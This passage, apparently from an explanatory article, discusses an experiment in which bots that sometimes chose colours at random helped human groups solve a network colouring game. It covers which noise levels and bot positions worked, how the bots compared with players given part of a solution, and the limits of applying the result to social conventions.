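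That is one success in nine comparisons. If none of the bots had any effect and the comparisons were independent, about one in eight such experiments would produce at least one result this strong by chance. However, a test of all the conditions together also found a difference, and the result became stronger when Shirado and Christakis allowed for how many valid colourings each network had. It is less certain which combination of bot position and noise level works best. Groups whose bots had few neighbours and 30 per cent noise had the shortest median time, 71 seconds, but six of those twenty groups never finished, and the improvement over people alone was not significant.

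The well-connected bots show why a moderate amount of noise might be best. Without random picks, they reduced the number of conflicts but made the unresolvable ones last longer. With 30 per cent random picks, they broke up the unresolvable conflicts but created too many new ones. With 10 per cent, they reduced both. They also made players near the centre more willing to choose a colour that was worse for the moment, and players at the edge less willing. Conflicts between people who had no link to a bot also became easier to resolve.

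In another condition, three central players kept fixed colours that belonged to a known solution. Those groups solved 18 of 20 games, with a median time of 133 seconds, which was not significantly different from groups with the noisy bots. Three bots that could see only their neighbours' colours, and sometimes chose at random, were therefore about as useful as three players given part of the solution. But the noisier the bots were, the less satisfied their human neighbours were.

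The game rewards players for differing from their neighbours, so its result doesn't carry over directly to the couplings that farmers share. A farmer who buys the wrong coupling by mistake usually changes back. But a bot that takes a neighbour's colour gives that neighbour a reason to change, and one change can lead to others until the conflict disappears. The players are looking for one of many workable patterns and have no inferior convention to leave. There is also no hidden fact about which colour is better, so the experiment can't show whether trembles help people learn. In a commentary on the experiment, the economist Gächter suggests using its method to find how much noise works best, and where to put it, in other networks and with other incentives.

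Noise also could not undo a solution, because the game ended as soon as the group found one. Each bot made a choice every 1.5 seconds. If three bots with 10 per cent noise had kept playing, one of them would have changed colour at random about every seven or eight seconds, and few solutions would have lasted long.
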